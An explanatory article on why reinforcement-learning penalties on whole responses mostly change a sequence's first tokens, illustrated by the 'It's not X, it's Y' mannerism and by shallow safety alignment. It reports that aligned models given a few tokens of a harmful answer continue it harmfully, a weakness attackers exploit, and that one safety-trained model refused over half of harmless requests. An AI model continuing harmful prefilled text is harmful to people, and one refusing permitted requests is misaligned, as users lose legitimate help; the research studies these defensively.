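# Why reinforcement learning fine-tuning struggles to suppress undesired outputs that span many coupled tokens

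## How reinforcement learning changes what a language model writes

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. The model writes answers to prompts, and a scoring system gives each answer a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make answers like those that scored well more likely and answers like those that scored badly less likely. OpenAI says, in an account of its ChatGPT updates quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it takes a pre-trained base model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources.

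Developers use reinforcement learning to encourage good answers and to remove undesired output, from insults to clichés. Removal is difficult when the undesired output is a sequence of words that are each unobjectionable. The model generates one word at a time but usually receives a single reward for the whole answer, and the same words appear often in good answers. It is therefore not obvious which word choices a penalty should discourage.

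### Tokens and probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens: whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, all from a fixed vocabulary. At every position the network computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

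Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first logit falls to 0, the probabilities become about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The second and third tokens become more likely even though their logits did not change, because the probabilities must sum to one.

The model draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and computes a fresh set of logits for the next position. Each probability is therefore conditional on everything before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

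$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one term per token.

### From reward to update

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a policy, and the basic update is the policy gradient. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, state it in its simplest form, an algorithm called REINFORCE. In slightly simplified notation, the training step follows

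$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of the sampled text fastest. The factor in front of it is the reward $r$ minus a baseline $b$, typically an estimate of the average reward. The update makes texts more likely if their reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. The part of the update that makes texts less likely is called the negative gradient. Since the log-probability is a sum over tokens, the same factor multiplies every token's term. The expectation is over texts sampled from the current model, so the probability of a bad text that is never sampled changes only as a side effect of updates on other texts.

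The reward may come from a rule, such as a check of a mathematical answer, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Either can favour outputs its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that, from GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that one reward signal in that training scored answers with such words above otherwise similar answers without them. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. This habit is relatively easy to detect because "goblin" is a single word that few answers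 need.

The algorithms in common use differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) treats each token as a separate action and trains another network, the critic, to predict from the unfinished text how much reward will follow. From these predictions PPO estimates an advantage, meaning how much better or worse things went than expected, and the estimate can vary from token to token. PPO also clips the update when a token's new probability strays too far from its old one. Leave-one-out REINFORCE, or RLOO, has no critic. It treats the whole response as one action, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the average of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also compares responses to one prompt. Its advantage, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024)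 gives it, is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose three of four responses earn a reward of 1 and the fourth, which contains something unwanted, earns 0. RLOO assigns an advantage of one third to each good response and −1 to the bad one, while GRPO assigns about 0.58 and −1.73. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) indexes the GRPO advantage by token, but its formula gives the same value to every token in a response, so every token of the bad response receives −1.73.

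PPO's critic could in principle do better. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, doubted that it was worth the trouble, since people rate only full responses and no token in the middle has a true reward. In their experiments on Llama and Pythia models, a plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. Zhao and colleagues found PPO and RLOO roughly equal. But both groups compared the quality of whole answers, and a critic that located a few bad tokens in a long response might barely change such a score.

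Most of these methods add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the version that Ahmadian and colleagues describe, training maximises

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where the reference is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Without this charge the model can chase the reward into incoherent text. The charge covers every kind of movement, though, including the desired one: a model that has given up one of the original's frequent habits has moved away from the original and pays for the distance. Practice varies. The standard form of GRPO puts the KL term directly in the loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* leaves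 it out.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without reinforcement learning. It takes a fixed collection of pairs, each with a preferred response $y_+$ and a rejected response $y_-$, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference did. DPO needs no reward model and draws no samples during training. It shares the negative gradient with reinforcement learning, and both work with the log-probabilities of whole responses, so findings about one often bear on the other. They do not carry over automatically. The rejected half of a DPO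 pair may be a text that the model would almost never write, whereas a policy gradient can only push down what the model has just written.

### An undesired sequence of ordinary tokens

An undesired sequence is a run of tokens that is unwanted as a whole, though each token may be harmless alone. One example is the formula "It's not X, it's Y", as in "It's not a course, it's a journey", which readers now see as a mark of machine writing. A list of forbidden words can't catch it, because its fixed words are among the most common in English and X and Y can be anything.

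The entry token is the token at which the text first turns towards the undesired sequence. In "It's not X, it's Y", that token is "not", because many other sentences also begin with "It's". The continuation is the tokens that follow, up to the end of Y. A benign neighbour is acceptable text that shares tokens with the undesired sequence, such as "It's not raining". Another is "It's not the processor, it's the disk", which shares the entire form but is acceptable as a reply to someone whose new processor failed to speed up a slow computer.

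*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) counted the formula 6.3 times as often in the output of some models as in human writing. Later measurements of related forms also found higher rates in model output, though by widely varying amounts. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models and found the Mandarin equivalent at 2.5 to 9.2 times the density of a human reference, though that reference contained only 38 instances. An industry study by Druck and colleagues, cited in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), covers a broader family of corrective phrases and reports roughly 12 times the human rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, puts "not only X, but Y" at three times the human rate, according to Il Post's *Perché i chatbot sono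 fissati con* (2026).

The rate also varies by genre. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) compared three sizes of Anthropic's Claude with human writers and found that Claude's rate was about 2.2 times the human rate in speeches but only 0.2 times in informal questions and answers. The samples were small, and Boggia reports that neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of genres tested. Even the model with the highest rate in the study by Peng and colleagues produced fewer than nine instances per 10,000 Chinese characters.

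It is less clear why models acquired the habit. Peng and colleagues gave five reward models pairs of answers that differed only in the order of the correction, "not X, but Y" or "Y, not X". Excluding ties, three of the five preferred "not X, but Y" in 68.3% to 76.8% of comparisons, even where the context did not call for a correction; one tended to prefer the reverse order. In open models of seven to eight billion parameters, the construction also became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO. Zamaraeva and colleagues counted uses of "rather than" in English research papers written by successive versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, and found no increase after DPO or reinforcement learning. The two studies covered different languages, phrases and tasks, so both results can be right. The training details of the commercial models that overuse the formula most are not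 public. If their reward models have the preference that Peng and colleagues measured, a penalty on the formula has to work against the rest of the reward.

### Three kinds of coupling

Tokens are coupled when training cannot change their probabilities independently. In a sequence such as the running example this happens in three ways.

The probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. After "It's not a course," the token "it's" may be almost certain, though it would be improbable after most other commas. The probability of the whole sequence is the probability of the entry token, "not", times the probability of the continuation given that token. Training can lower either factor. Making "not" less likely reduces the probability of every text that contains "It's not", while making the second "it's" less likely affects only texts that have already reached that point.

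Good and bad text share tokens, which is a problem even for single words. Paech and colleagues point out that if "catatonic" is split into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also bans every other word that starts with it. The overlap is greater for whole phrases. Peng and colleagues sorted 307 uses of the Mandarin construction by whether the context had made X a real possibility and whether denying X told the reader anything. A language model labelled the uses, and the researchers then audited the labels. They found that 45.9% of the uses were useful, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, and 1.3% were faulty. A penalty based on the form alone would discourage the useful 45.9% as much as the rest.

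The same weights produce all the logits. A training step that lowers the logit for "not" after "It's" in a paragraph about online courses therefore changes weights that also help compute the logits for other tokens and other prompts. These changes may affect outputs well beyond the one being trained, as when mentions of goblins spread from the Nerdy personality into answers where nobody had asked for that personality. This is weak evidence for the effect of shared weights alone, because The Decoder attributes the spread to a feedback loop during training.

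### Three tests of success

Because the tokens are coupled, a single number is not enough to judge whether suppression has worked. Suppose a model writes "not" after "It's" with probability 0.2, and after "It's not" it completes the unwanted formula half the time. The formula then follows "It's" with probability 0.1, and harmless sentences such as "It's not raining" account for the other 0.1. One training run cuts the probability of "not" to 0.02 and changes nothing else. Another leaves it at 0.2 but cuts the chance of completing the formula from 0.5 to 0.05. Both runs reduce the formula's probability from 0.1 to 0.01.

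| | Before training | "Not" made rarer | Completion made rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula after "It's" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Formula after "It's not" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Harmless "It's not…" after "It's" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The obvious test is how often the sequence appears in normal sampling, and the two runs score the same on it. For a mannerism, the target should seldom be zero. Boggia argues for matching the human rate in each genre, which requires a separate human baseline for each. For dangerous text, the target is as near zero as possible. Counting samples works poorly there because, as Zhao and colleagues observe, a one-in-a-million failure still matters when a model answers billions of queries. In a toy experiment, they calculated the total probability of bad outputs exactly, but only by limiting the output to two tokens, and even that took about 50,000 evaluations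 of a small model.

A second test measures how likely the model is to complete the sequence once it has begun. The run that made "not" rarer fails this test. Its model still completes the formula half the time after "It's not", whether a user typed those words or the model sampled them. Measuring this requires supplying the opening and computing the probability of the continuation, because a count of ordinary outputs does not reveal it.

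The last test is how much suppression harms good text. In the invented case, the same run removed nine tenths of the harmless "It's not" sentences. Real evaluations usually measure broader damage. Paech and colleagues, for instance, tracked judged writing quality, variety of vocabulary, and scores on MMLU (knowledge questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Such measures can show that a model has become repetitive or less able, but they could easily miss that it no longer writes "It's not the processor, it's the disk" when someone needs to hear it. Detecting that requires judging each use in context, as Peng and colleagues did for 307 sentences.

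## How a penalty on a whole sequence is divided among its tokens

The two hypothetical training runs in the table above cut the formula "It's not X, it's Y" by the same amount, one by making "not" rarer and the other by making the completion rarer. A penalty on the finished text does not specify which of the two should become rarer. If the undesired sequence is a fixed string of tokens, the softmax function makes the token the model is least certain about change most, and that is often the entry token.

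### The push on each token

Suppose the undesired sequence has $T$ tokens with conditional probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, whose product $P$ is the probability of the whole sequence. The sequence gets a reward of −1 and every other text gets 0, so the expected reward is $-P$. Assume also that each context has its own logits, which training can adjust without affecting any other context. Real networks violate this assumption because they share weights across contexts, but it isolates the penalty's effect.

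Let $z_t$ be the logit of the undesired token at position $t$. It affects $P$ only through $p_t$, and the derivative of $\log p_t$ with respect to $z_t$ is $1-p_t$. The expected policy gradient on that logit is therefore

$$\frac{\partial(-P)}{\partial z_t}=-P\,\frac{\partial\log p_t}{\partial z_t}=-P(1-p_t).$$

$P$ is the same for every token in the sequence, so each token's share of the push is proportional to $1-p_t$. This is because softmax is nearly flat when one token dominates. Lowering a token's logit by 1 cuts a probability of 0.2 to 0.08, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.97.

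The table shows a three-token sequence with probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.99, so $P$ is 0.178. The calculation assumes that the model has two options at each position and that the logit of the alternative stays fixed. These figures and the worked example after them are original calculations, not published results.

| | Entry token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
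| Push on the logit | −0.143 | −0.018 | −0.0018 |
| Probability after one step of size 1 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Probability after many small steps | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

The penalty pushes the first token 80 times as hard as the last. After one step, the model is still about 89% likely to finish the sequence once it has begun. The bottom row shows the probabilities when training continues until the first token's probability is 0.002. By then the whole sequence is about 110 times rarer than before, but the model is still 81% likely to finish it once it has begun. The other two probabilities in that row follow from the fact that, in small steps, $\ell_t+e^{\ell_t}$ falls by the same amount at every position, where $\ell_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$ is the log-odds of the undesired token.

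This imbalance arises even when every token has the same advantage, as in GRPO. The advantage multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability, and that gradient shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled response does not correct the imbalance, because it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

The calculation is different for a pattern with open slots, such as the X and Y of "It's not X, it's Y". Let $d$ be the probability that the model reaches a certain context and $\pi_v$ the probability that it then writes token $v$. Let $H_v$ be the probability that the text will end up containing the pattern if the model writes $v$, and $\bar H$ the average of this over all the tokens it might write. The expected push on the logit of $v$ is

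$$-d\,\pi_v\,(H_v-\bar H).$$

For a fixed sequence this reduces to $-P(1-p_t)$. But suppose that "course" has a probability of 0.1 after "It's not a", and that every other noun is just as likely to lead to the full formula. Then $H_v$ equals $\bar H$ and the expected push on "course" is zero, even though its probability is far from 1. A single penalised response that contains "course" pushes it down, but responses that complete the formula with other nouns push it back up, and the two effects cancel only on average. So the expected push on a token depends on how much it changes the chance of the undesired outcome, while any one batch of samples also changes the probabilities of words that don't affect that chance.

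### Good text with the same entry token

Making the entry token rarer also affects acceptable text that begins with it. Let A be the entry token, with probability $a$. After A, the model writes either B with probability $b$, completing the undesired sequence, or G with probability $1-b$, leading to acceptable text. The penalised text "A B" has probability $ab$. By the formula for a fixed sequence, a training step of size $s$ lowers the logit of A by $s\,ab(1-a)$ and the logit of B by $s\,ab(1-b)$.

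These changes pull the good text "A G" in opposite directions. The fall in A lowers its log-probability by $s\,ab(1-a)^2$. The fall in B leaves more probability for G and raises it by $s\,ab\cdot b(1-b)$. To first order, which means for small steps, the total change is

$$\Delta\log p(\text{A G})=-s\,ab\,\big[(1-a)^2-b(1-b)\big].$$

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$, the bracket is 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72 and the change is −0.065$s$, so a step of size 1 makes the good text about 6% less likely. With $a=0.8$ and $b=0.5$, the bracket is 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21 and the change is +0.084$s$, so the same step makes the good text about 8% more likely. The good text becomes more likely when the model already writes A almost every time and its probabilities for what comes next are close to even.

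Since $b(1-b)$ is never more than 0.25, good text always loses probability when A has a probability below one half. That threshold applies to the two-option model. It drops to about 0.29 if A has many individually rare alternatives and training adjusts all the logits. In the running example, with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.5$, $a$ is below both thresholds. The log-probability of the formula, which training is meant to remove, falls by 0.089$s$, and that of harmless sentences such as "It's not raining" falls by 0.039$s$, a bit under half as much. Nothing in the reward opposes this, because "It's not raining" earns 0, the same as the text that replaces it.

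A gain may also be temporary. If training continues in small steps from $a=0.8$ and $b=0.5$, the probability of "A G" rises from 0.40 to about 0.57. It then falls, and is 0.48 when the probability of A is 0.5 and that of the undesired text is 0.016. B is already rare after A by then, so further training mostly makes A less likely.

### Low-probability tokens in reinforcement learning

The factor $1-p_t$ also governs updates in real networks trained with GRPO. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) derived lower and upper bounds on the gradient that a single token produces at any layer. Both bounds are proportional to $1-p_t$, as long as no layer flattens or amplifies small changes without limit. When they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles, the gradient over all its weights was also roughly proportional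 to $1-p_t$.

When the model was updated on one group of tokens at a time, training on tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than training on the high-probability tokens themselves did. In an ordinary update, slightly less than half of the tokens above 0.75 in well-scored responses became more likely, although the update was meant to raise the probability of all of them. The low-probability tokens thus produced the largest gradients, which acted through the shared weights and outweighed the adjustments intended for the other tokens.

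Yang and colleagues tried two corrections. Advantage Reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by $\alpha p_t+(1-\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that low-probability tokens count for less. Lopti updates the model on the low-probability tokens first and then on the high-probability ones, so that the second update can repair damage from the first. On the logic puzzles, a three-billion-parameter model improved on plain GRPO by 35.9% with reweighting, 38.5% with Lopti and 46.2% with both. The gains were much smaller in mathematics. With one training set, reweighting raised the average score from 38.98 to 40.01 and Lopti raised it to 39.59. Lopti also takes more computation, and reversing its order made training collapse.

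These experiments rewarded correct reasoning and did not try to suppress anything, so they confirm the mechanism but don't show that either correction would help with an undesired sequence. Reweighting would probably help only a little. With $\alpha=0.3$, the value used for the puzzles, the push on the first token of the three-token example would still be 61 times the push on the last, and even with $\alpha=1$ it would be 16 times as large. Reweighting also narrows the gap by weakening the push on the entry token, without strengthening the push on the continuation.

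### Shallow safety alignment

Harmful answers to dangerous requests are the best-documented example of an undesired sequence with an intact continuation. Safety alignment trains a model to refuse such requests. A refusal and a harmful answer usually diverge within a few words ("I cannot" versus "Sure, here is"), so the entry tokens are at the very start of the response.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared aligned models with their base models. They took harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and measured how far the two models' next-token predictions differed (their KL divergence) at each position. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. They called this shallow safety alignment. In the extreme case, which they used as an illustration, the first token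 of a harmful answer has probability 0, but the rest of the answer has probability 1 given that token.

Two further experiments showed how strongly the opening of an answer affects the rest. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had received no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. Given the opening words of a refusal, it did so for only 2.1% to 16.4%, depending on the words. The aligned version gave no harmful answers under normal conditions. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and given the first 40, in 57.0%. Attackers exploit this weakness, which is one reason safety researchers have studied it closely.

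The aligned model therefore passed the first of the three tests described earlier, the rate in normal sampling, but did badly on the second, the probability of completing a sequence once it has begun. The division formula predicts this pattern, but the result is not clean evidence about reinforcement learning. Developers typically align chat models with a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and preference-based methods, and comparing the finished model with the base model cannot separate their effects. The models are also small and several generations old.

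### Why the change stays near the beginning

Qi and colleagues gave a different reason for each kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates responses written by people, and people don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses. Once it reliably starts with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for continuing one with more harmful text.

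Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, traces the problem to the gradient itself. The analysis covers an objective that combines expected harm with a KL penalty, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished text, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that the contribution of position $t$ to the gradient of expected harm is the average, over the texts that might precede it, of

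$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big).$$

The covariance is taken over the possible tokens at that position, and it is zero if they all lead to the same expected harm. This covariance formula generalizes the one for open slots, where "course" received no push because every other noun was equally likely to complete the pattern. Young defines the "harm horizon" as the point at which the first tokens have fully determined the harm, and shows that no position beyond it contributes to the gradient.

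Few answers have an exact horizon, so Young also defines a graded measure, the harm information of a position. It is the average variance in expected harm that the token at that position resolves. In the three-token example, the first token accounts for about 87% of the total, the second for 12% and the third for 1%. The gradient at a position is at most a constant times the square root of its harm information. For a weak penalty, Young finds that the KL divergence from the base model at each position also has an upper bound proportional to the harm information. That would explain the concentration measured in 2024, though Young reports no experiments.

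From these results Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation. This holds when the beginning really does settle the harm. It goes too far when a harmless continuation is still possible. If $\lambda$ is the weight on harm, the exact optimum of the objective gives each text a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y)}.$$

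With $\lambda=4.6$, a fully harmful text becomes about 100 times less likely relative to harmless ones. In the three-token example, this optimum gives the entry token a probability of about 0.03 and the continuation 0.08, whereas prolonged training on the penalty alone left the continuation at 0.81. The optimum also preserves the relative probabilities of all acceptable texts, so benign neighbours do not become less likely relative to other good text.

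The objective can therefore favour deep suppression, but this is difficult to reach by gradient steps. The first steps act mostly on the entry token, and the model then seldom reaches the contexts where the continuation needs correcting. Young acknowledges that the equilibrium analysis describes the end point of training, not the path to it, and that training may never reach such an optimum if it stops early.

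*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but not for reinforcement learning. The proof assumes that once a response has begun as a refusal or as a harmful answer, the base model gives every later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, for a small $\epsilon$. The gradient of the model's predictions at late positions is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. Training therefore acts mainly on the first few tokens, because the base model can already write the rest of the refusal.

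To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of response, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the opening positions but levelled off well below 1. The researchers argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, where many wordings are acceptable, and describe the result as a soft version of their assumption. But with $\epsilon=0.5$, their bound equals $C$ and no longer guarantees that late gradients are small.

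Young's analysis fits this measurement better. A model may be unsure which word comes next in a harmful answer and still be nearly certain that the answer will be harmful. In reinforcement learning with a penalty on harm, uncertainty about the next word contributes nothing to the expected gradient. Supervised training instead rewards the exact words of the example refusal, so it should still produce sizeable updates at late positions, which teach the model a particular wording and add little to its safety.

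Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute the pattern to position. They argue that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while the signal for later tokens weakens along longer chains of computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured a KL divergence from the base model of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones. The decline fits the other accounts equally well, because the early tokens of a refusal are also the decisive ones. If the decisive token comes later in a response, the opening tokens should still change more under the positional account, whereas the covariance formula predicts that the change will move to the decisive token.

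The reward may further concentrate the penalty on early tokens. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained reward models and DPO models on shortened responses and found that the signal distinguishing preferred responses often lies in their early tokens. A reward model that has learned mainly from openings would pass this bias on to reinforcement learning, even where the harm depends on later tokens.

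### Training the model to recover

If training seldom reaches the contexts that follow a bad beginning, one remedy is to put the model there deliberately. Qi, Panda and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The model learned to refuse at once in half of the training cases, and to break off and refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in the other half. Ordinary training data lacks such text because switching to a refusal in mid-sentence is not natural English. To protect the model's other abilities, they mixed in harmless requests with the model's own earlier answers.

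This was supervised fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which its developers had already aligned. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, fine-tuning reduced the share of harmful continuations from 42.1% to 2.8%. When it was given 40 tokens, the share fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The KL divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as expected if the model had learned something new there. The win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model, fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

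A model trained to recover from harmful openings recovers less reliably when the harmful text appears later in the response. Lyu and colleagues trained a model on harmful openings of 50 tokens, then tested it with harmful spans of 25 to 100 tokens. When the span came at the start of the response, the model continued harmfully in 3.8% to 20.9% of cases, more often when the span was longer. When the span came after part of a refusal, it did so in 18.4% to 34.3% of cases.

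The researchers then trained on harmful spans at random positions, choosing for each example whichever of 32 candidate positions made the model most likely to continue harmfully. This reduced the rate of harmful continuations after later spans to between 2.7% and 5.9%. For spans at the start, the rate was 6.5% to 21.2%, slightly worse at most lengths than with the first kind of recovery training. Recovery training evidently needs examples with the undesired sequence in positions similar to those where it will occur, and a mannerism could occur in any sentence.

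Young proposes adding recovery to the objective itself, through a penalty whenever the model fails to write a token that starts a refusal after harmful text. Where the harm is already settled, the effect has an exact form. If the base model would start to recover with probability $q_0$ and the penalty at that position has strength $\mu$, the optimal probability $q$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}+\mu.$$

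For example, a penalty of strength 5 raises a recovery probability of 1% to about 60%, which produces a KL divergence from the base model of about 2.1 nats at that position. If the base model would recover only once in a million times, the same penalty raises the probability to only about 0.015%. Young also points out that breaking off may sometimes be worse than finishing a response and adding context. The proposal has only been worked out mathematically, and a real network may be unable to apply the ideal correction after every possible bad beginning.

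Bach and colleagues changed later tokens without writing any recovery examples. At each position they compared an aligned model with its base model and lowered the logits of the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were harmful in themselves. After a harmful opening of four tokens, the share of harmful continuations fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while scores on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 68.0 to 66.8. Because this method requires running both models during generation, the researchers also trained a single model to imitate an exaggerated version of the difference between the two, with an extra penalty on the favoured tokens. This training is distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions, and it involves no reinforcement learning.

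For "It's not X, it's Y", recovery examples would continue "It's not a course" with something other than the formula, perhaps "so nobody will grade you". They would make the completion rarer without changing how often the model writes "not", which is the better of the two outcomes in the earlier table. However, the experiments described here all concerned harmful requests, where breaking off is almost always right. A model trained to avoid the formula every time would lose useful corrections such as "It's not the processor, it's the disk".

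### Moving the decision into the open

Another approach lets training concentrate on the tokens that determine the outcome, but moves that decision to a more suitable place in the output. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model first write a brief assessment of what the user intends and whether the answer could do harm. The model then writes an explicit decision, either COMPLY or REFUSE, before writing its reply. The model was trained with GRPO, so the evidence comes from reinforcement learning.

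One version of the reward uses a simple rule to check whether the decision matches the type of conversation. The researchers know the type in advance because they built each conversation from a harmful or harmless starting point. The rule also requires a reply after the decision, because otherwise the model could avoid the task by writing REFUSE and stopping. A second version uses another language model to judge the reply and allows a third decision, to redirect the user safely.

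The table gives the results for the rule-based version. The two refusal columns show how often the model refused harmless requests from XSTest and XSB, two collections designed to detect excessive caution. The quality score runs from 1 to 10.

| Model | Safe replies | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, XSB | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 6.20 |
| With the new format only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% | 5.61 |
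| With the format and GRPO | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% | 5.86 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% | 6.08 |
| With the new format only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% | 7.33 |
| With the format and GRPO | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% | 7.36 |

Asking for an assessment and a decision helped even without training, but training produced most of the improvement in Llama and nearly half of that in Qwen. Both trained models also refused more than half of the harmless XSB requests, which resemble harmful ones. This is a considerable side effect, although Ma and colleagues describe the side effects as modest. An explicit decision concentrates the penalty in one place but doesn't ensure that the model correctly separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

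The researchers also removed parts of the design from the Llama version. Without the decision line, safety fell on every test, and in conversations written by human testers it fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment did less damage and mainly made the decisions less accurate. When the researchers applied the gradient only to the tokens up to and including the decision, the model still learned to reply safely, though it refused harmless requests somewhat more often. The words of the reply received no direct training, but they changed because the model wrote them after a different decision.

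Ma and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the model before and after GRPO, using the same instructions for both. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply, rather than concentrating in the first few tokens. This helps to choose between the explanations of shallow alignment, because the covariance formula predicts this pattern when the decisive token comes later, and position alone does not easily explain it. The test is imperfect because the rule-based reward is computed directly from the decision, and so singles it out for training.

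The reply still depends on what precedes it. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply could become either safer or less safe, although training had also made the replies somewhat safer. This design would also be harder to apply to a mannerism such as "It's not X, it's Y". A dangerous request calls for one decision per reply, but a mannerism can begin in any sentence, so the model would have to assess each sentence before writing it.

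## How shared weights carry a penalty to other text

The calculations so far gave every context its own logits, so a penalty on "It's not a course, it's a journey" could not affect a sentence in another answer. A real network uses the same weights for all contexts, so the penalty can affect that sentence too. The size of the effect depends on how similarly the network represents the two contexts and on how much probability it assigned to the tokens.

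### The effect of one token on another

Take a batch of sampled responses with $N$ tokens in total. Token $k$, a particular word at a particular place in one response, has advantage $A_k$, which under GRPO is the same for the whole response. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to all the network's weights. With a learning rate of $\eta$, one policy-gradient step changes the weights by

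$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}A_k\,g_k.$$

Now take any token $j$, in the batch or in some other text. For a small step, its log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the weights. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, write the result as

$$\Delta\log p_j\approx\langle g_j,\Delta\theta\rangle=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k}\langle g_j,g_k\rangle\,A_k.$$

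The inner product $\langle g_j,g_k\rangle$ is positive when a change that makes token $k$ more likely also makes token $j$ more likely. If $j$ is in the batch, one term of the sum comes from its own advantage and the rest come from other tokens. With separate logits, every term from a different context was zero.

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) derived a more general version for any network that ends in a softmax. In their example with handwritten digits, training on an image of a 4 also makes the network more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, because it represents the two digits similarly. They suggest that the same mechanism may lead a language model to answer one question with phrases or facts from the response it was trained to give to another. Their experiments on language models used supervised and preference training, but the derivation does not depend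 on where the advantages come from.

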